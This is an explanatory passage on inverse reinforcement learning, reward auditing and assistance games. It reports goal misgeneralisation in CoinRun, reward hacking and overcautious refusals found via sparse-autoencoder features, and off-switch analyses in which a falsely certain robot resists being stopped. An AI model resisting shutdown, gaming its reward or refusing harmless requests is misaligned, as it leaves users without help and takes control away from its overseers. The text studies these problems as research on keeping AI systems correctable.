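Engineers who infer a reward from demonstrations have no true reward to compare it with. Gleave and colleagues suggest learning several rewards by different methods and looking for a large group that agree. This would catch chance errors in training, but not a wrong assumption that all the methods share.

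### When the policy pursues something else

CoinRun is a platform game in which an agent earns 10 points for touching a coin and nothing for anything else. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels with the coin elsewhere. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than the reward it was trained on.

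An auditor who read the training reward would have found nothing wrong with it. It rewarded coins, as its designers intended, but the policy had learned to move to the right.

The value function did not predict the agent's behavior reliably either. It assigned high values to positions near the end wall whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it in all 114 trials in which it got that far, leaving the position with the highest estimated value. The policy therefore pursued neither the reward nor the value function it had trained on.

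A saved reward could still help people detect mistakes, since the true CoinRun reward stays at zero while an agent runs past the coin. SAILOR's and R-AIRL's learned rewards detected some mistakes in a similar way. But an inferred reward comes from the same demonstrations as the policy. If every recording ends with the expert touching a coin at the right-hand end, "touch the coin" and "reach the end" explain the recordings equally well. If the inferred reward is for reaching the end, an agent that missed the coin would still receive the full reward. Langosco and colleagues compare goal misgeneralisation to this ambiguity in IRL.

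The reward and the policy might resolve the ambiguity in the data differently, as the policy and the value function did in CoinRun. An engineer who saw them disagree would learn that the data was ambiguous, but not whether the reward or the policy was right. A person who knows the intended goal could find out by moving the coin in a test picture and checking the reward's output. Running the policy on the altered level would test the policy equally well, so keeping the reward mainly lets people test both.

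More varied training addresses the cause of goal misgeneralisation. The problem became much less common when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level later collected coins anywhere in the level.

### Inferring a reward from a finished model

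An auditor who has no saved reward can treat the finished system as the expert and infer a reward from its behaviour. The inferred reward describes what the system does, whereas a saved one describes what training encouraged. The auditor can also choose the situations to observe, such as levels with the coin in the middle, which is rarely possible when the only evidence is old recordings of a person.

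Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried this on two small language models that they had trained with RLHF to avoid toxic language. They inferred rewards by looking for a score that separated non-toxic text from toxic text by a wide margin. The rewards classified test sentences correctly 84% of the time for a model with 70 million parameters and 89% for one with 410 million. Retraining the smaller original model on its inferred reward cut the share of toxic continuations from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% for the original RLHF training. For the larger model, both kinds of training lowered the share only from 23.7% to about 22%.

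These results are weaker evidence for auditing than they seem, because the researchers had already sorted the text by toxicity, the property they were looking for. They also saved 60 versions of the smaller model's reward during training. Eight of these classified text about equally well but differed in whether they mainly penalised toxicity or rewarded its absence. Joselowitz and colleagues consider this variety useful because an engineer can choose the version that suits the task. But it also makes it harder for an auditor to tell what the model learned, a familiar problem in IRL, where different rewards can fit the same behaviour.

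*IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to pick out the one answer written by the RLHF-trained model from a set of five, where the other four come from the model before RLHF. The text doesn't need to be sorted first. If RLHF reached its optimum, the network's score approximates the reward that RLHF used. The DPO formula would give an equivalent reward from the two models' probabilities, but this method requires only their answers, and it produces a separate network whose parts researchers can examine.

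Across five known reward models, the rebuilt rewards had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the originals. Policies trained on the rebuilt rewards won 46% to 49% of comparisons with the models they imitated, where 50% would mean no difference. So an engineer who deletes the reward can recover much of it if they keep the models from before and after training.

Beigi and colleagues then used a *sparse autoencoder*, which expresses a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. This splits each score into contributions that people can often label. In a model that wrote needlessly long answers, they found 22 features, including restating the question and adding unnecessary caveats, that contributed unusually much to the scores of bad examples. Across three kinds of reward hacking, the combined contribution of such features was higher for a hacked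 answer than for an ordinary one 86% to 91% of the time.

Finding the features does not change the model. Editing a reward changes behaviour immediately only if a planner uses that reward. Otherwise, someone has to retrain the policy. When Beigi and colleagues retrained an overcautious model with a penalty on the suspect features, its refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while it still refused about 91% of harmful ones. The method requires 100 to 500 known examples of the bad behaviour, so it is better for correcting a known fault than for finding an unknown one.

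### Keeping a distribution over rewards

A single reward conceals how uncertain the inference was. *Bayesian IRL* keeps every candidate reward and gives each a probability, using Bayes' rule:

$$P(R \mid \text{data}) \propto P(\text{data} \mid R)\,P(R)$$

$P(R)$ is the probability of reward $R$ before seeing the demonstrations, and $P(\text{data} \mid R)$ is how likely the expert would be to produce them under $R$. Suppose the delivery operator dislikes crowds either mildly or strongly, and both are equally likely at first. An operator with a mild dislike goes round the block on 60% of trips, and one with a strong dislike on 90%. After three trips round the block, the probability of a strong dislike is 0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.6³), or 77%. If the operator drives past the school gate on the fourth trip, that probability falls to 46%.

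Rewards that predict the same behaviour keep their original relative probabilities, so the choice of prior $P(R)$ matters however many trips the operator records. Saving the distribution over rewards, rather than one reward, keeps the alternatives available when new kinds of evidence arrive.

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) applied Bayesian IRL to finished language models. They compared answers from before and after RLHF in five rounds, starting each round from the distribution over rewards inferred in the previous one. As a test, they trained the original model on the average inferred reward. Training on the first round's reward led to reward hacking, in which the model avoided toxic words by writing broken, irrelevant text. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as well as the true reward did.

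The distribution also became wider as text differed more from the training data, with a correlation of 0.989 between the reward's variance and the distance from that data. An auditor could treat a wide distribution as a warning not to trust the score, although much of the correlation probably follows from the method, which multiplies uncertain weights by the text's features. A narrow distribution doesn't prove that the reward is correct. On a helpfulness task, the inferred reward agreed with the true preferences only about 73% of the time, even with a model of 8 billion parameters.

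### Learning the reward while acting

Bayesian IRL still learns the reward first and acts later. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined the two in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They describe a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. The robot chooses actions partly for their immediate results and partly for what it will learn from the human's response. These games are now usually called *assistance games*.

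The human also has a reason to behave differently from an expert working alone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey, reports a proof that it can be suboptimal in this game for the expert to act as though nobody were learning, as IRL usually assumes. For example, an operator training a delivery robot might take an unnecessary detour past a crowd to show how much distance to keep.

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) compares the two designs. In reward learning, one component infers the reward and another optimises it, while in assistance a single policy does both and can take account of what it expects to learn later. Suppose a delivery robot doesn't know whether a customer wants a parcel at the front or back door. With assistance, it could drive to the street while waiting for an answer, because that is useful under either possible reward. It could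 also skip questions whose answers would not change its route. A reward-learning robot must either settle the question before it leaves or act on a guess.

This flexibility takes a lot of computation, because the robot has to plan over its possible future beliefs as well as future states of the world. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the complexity exponentially by using the fact that the human knows the reward, but its problems were still fairly small. *AssistanceZero* (2025) adapts methods from game-playing AI to an assistant in a Minecraft-like world, where the user may have about $10^{400}$ different goals, too many for any robot to list as separate rewards and update one by one.

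### Why uncertainty can favour being switched off

Suppose the delivery robot is considering a shortcut across a lawn. It assigns a 60% chance that the customer would be glad of the time saved (a value of +1) and a 40% chance that crossing would ruin new grass (−2). The customer knows which is true and can switch the robot off.

| Robot's choice | Shortcut is good (60%) | Shortcut is bad (40%) | Expected value |
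|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the lawn | +1 | −2 | −0.2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the customer decide | +1 | 0 | 0.6 |

Deferring is best because the customer allows the good crossing and stops the bad one. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by the researchers who introduced cooperative IRL, derives this incentive from two assumptions: the human is at least somewhat rational, and the robot is uncertain about what the human wants. In general, if $u$ is the unknown value of acting and the human always chooses correctly, then

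$$\mathbb{E}[\max(u,0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[u],0)$$

The left side is the value of deferring, and the right side is the value of the best decision the robot can make alone.

A robot that kept only the average reward would miss this benefit. If it assigned the shortcut an 80% chance of being good, it would calculate an average value of 0.4 for crossing, and so would count being switched off as a loss of 0.4. With the full distribution, the same robot would calculate an expected value of 0.8 for letting the customer decide.

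The robot's incentive to defer weakens as the robot becomes more certain or the customer less reliable. Suppose the customer makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, whether the shortcut is good or bad. If the robot is 60% certain that the shortcut is good, deferring is best when $e$ is below 43%. That threshold falls to 33% at 80% certainty and 2% at 99%. A robot that is completely certain the shortcut is good gains nothing by deferring to a perfect customer, and does worse by deferring to one who might err.

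If the robot's certainty is justified, its refusal to stop does no harm by the customer's own standards, but unjustified certainty is dangerous and may look the same from outside. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs cases in which a programming error in the set of possible rewards removes the incentive to obey. For example, if the programmer forgot that a lawn could have new grass, the robot might give no probability to the crossing being harmful. It would then learn nothing from the customer's attempt to stop it, and would treat the attempt as a mistake.

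Designers can start with a wide range of possible rewards and limit how quickly the robot rules any of them out. This makes false certainty less likely, but it still only works if the range includes something close to the truth. Carey would prefer a system that obeys as long as one small, verified component works, even if its reward and prior are wrong, but finds problems with simple ways of building one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value does not depend on the robot's task, so obedience would not rest entirely on the robot's doubts about that task.

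The off-switch argument also assumes that people know what they want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies people who are still learning what they want by trying the options. Someone who has never used a shortcut may switch the robot off before either of them learns whether it was worthwhile.

Keeping and updating a distribution is not enough to make a robot correctable, even when the distribution includes the truth and the person makes no mistakes. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, prove this with a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. A wide shape needs two more at the side, and a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants the wide shape and places a block at the side, but the robot knows that someone who wanted the tall shape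 would do the same half the time. If it gave the wide shape a probability of $b$ beforehand, its probability afterwards is

$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

Starting from 25%, this reaches only 40%, so the robot puts the last block on top. If the person had placed a block on top instead, the robot would have completed the tall shape with one at the side. If $b$ is below one third, the person cannot prevent the wrong shape.

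Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by having the robot assume that the person chooses actions to communicate. Someone who wanted the tall shape could have made that clear by placing a block on top, so a block at the side must mean the wide shape. The robot becomes certain after one move, whatever it believed before. They prove that this is optimal when every goal has its own signal and the person gives up nothing by signalling, and they give an efficient algorithm for such cases.

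Someone who wants the tall shape but places a block at the side without thinking about how the robot will interpret it will now get the wide shape. The ordinary IRL robot, with its 25% starting belief, would have built the tall one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that the communicative reading still gives people more control, because there is always some action that gets them what they want.
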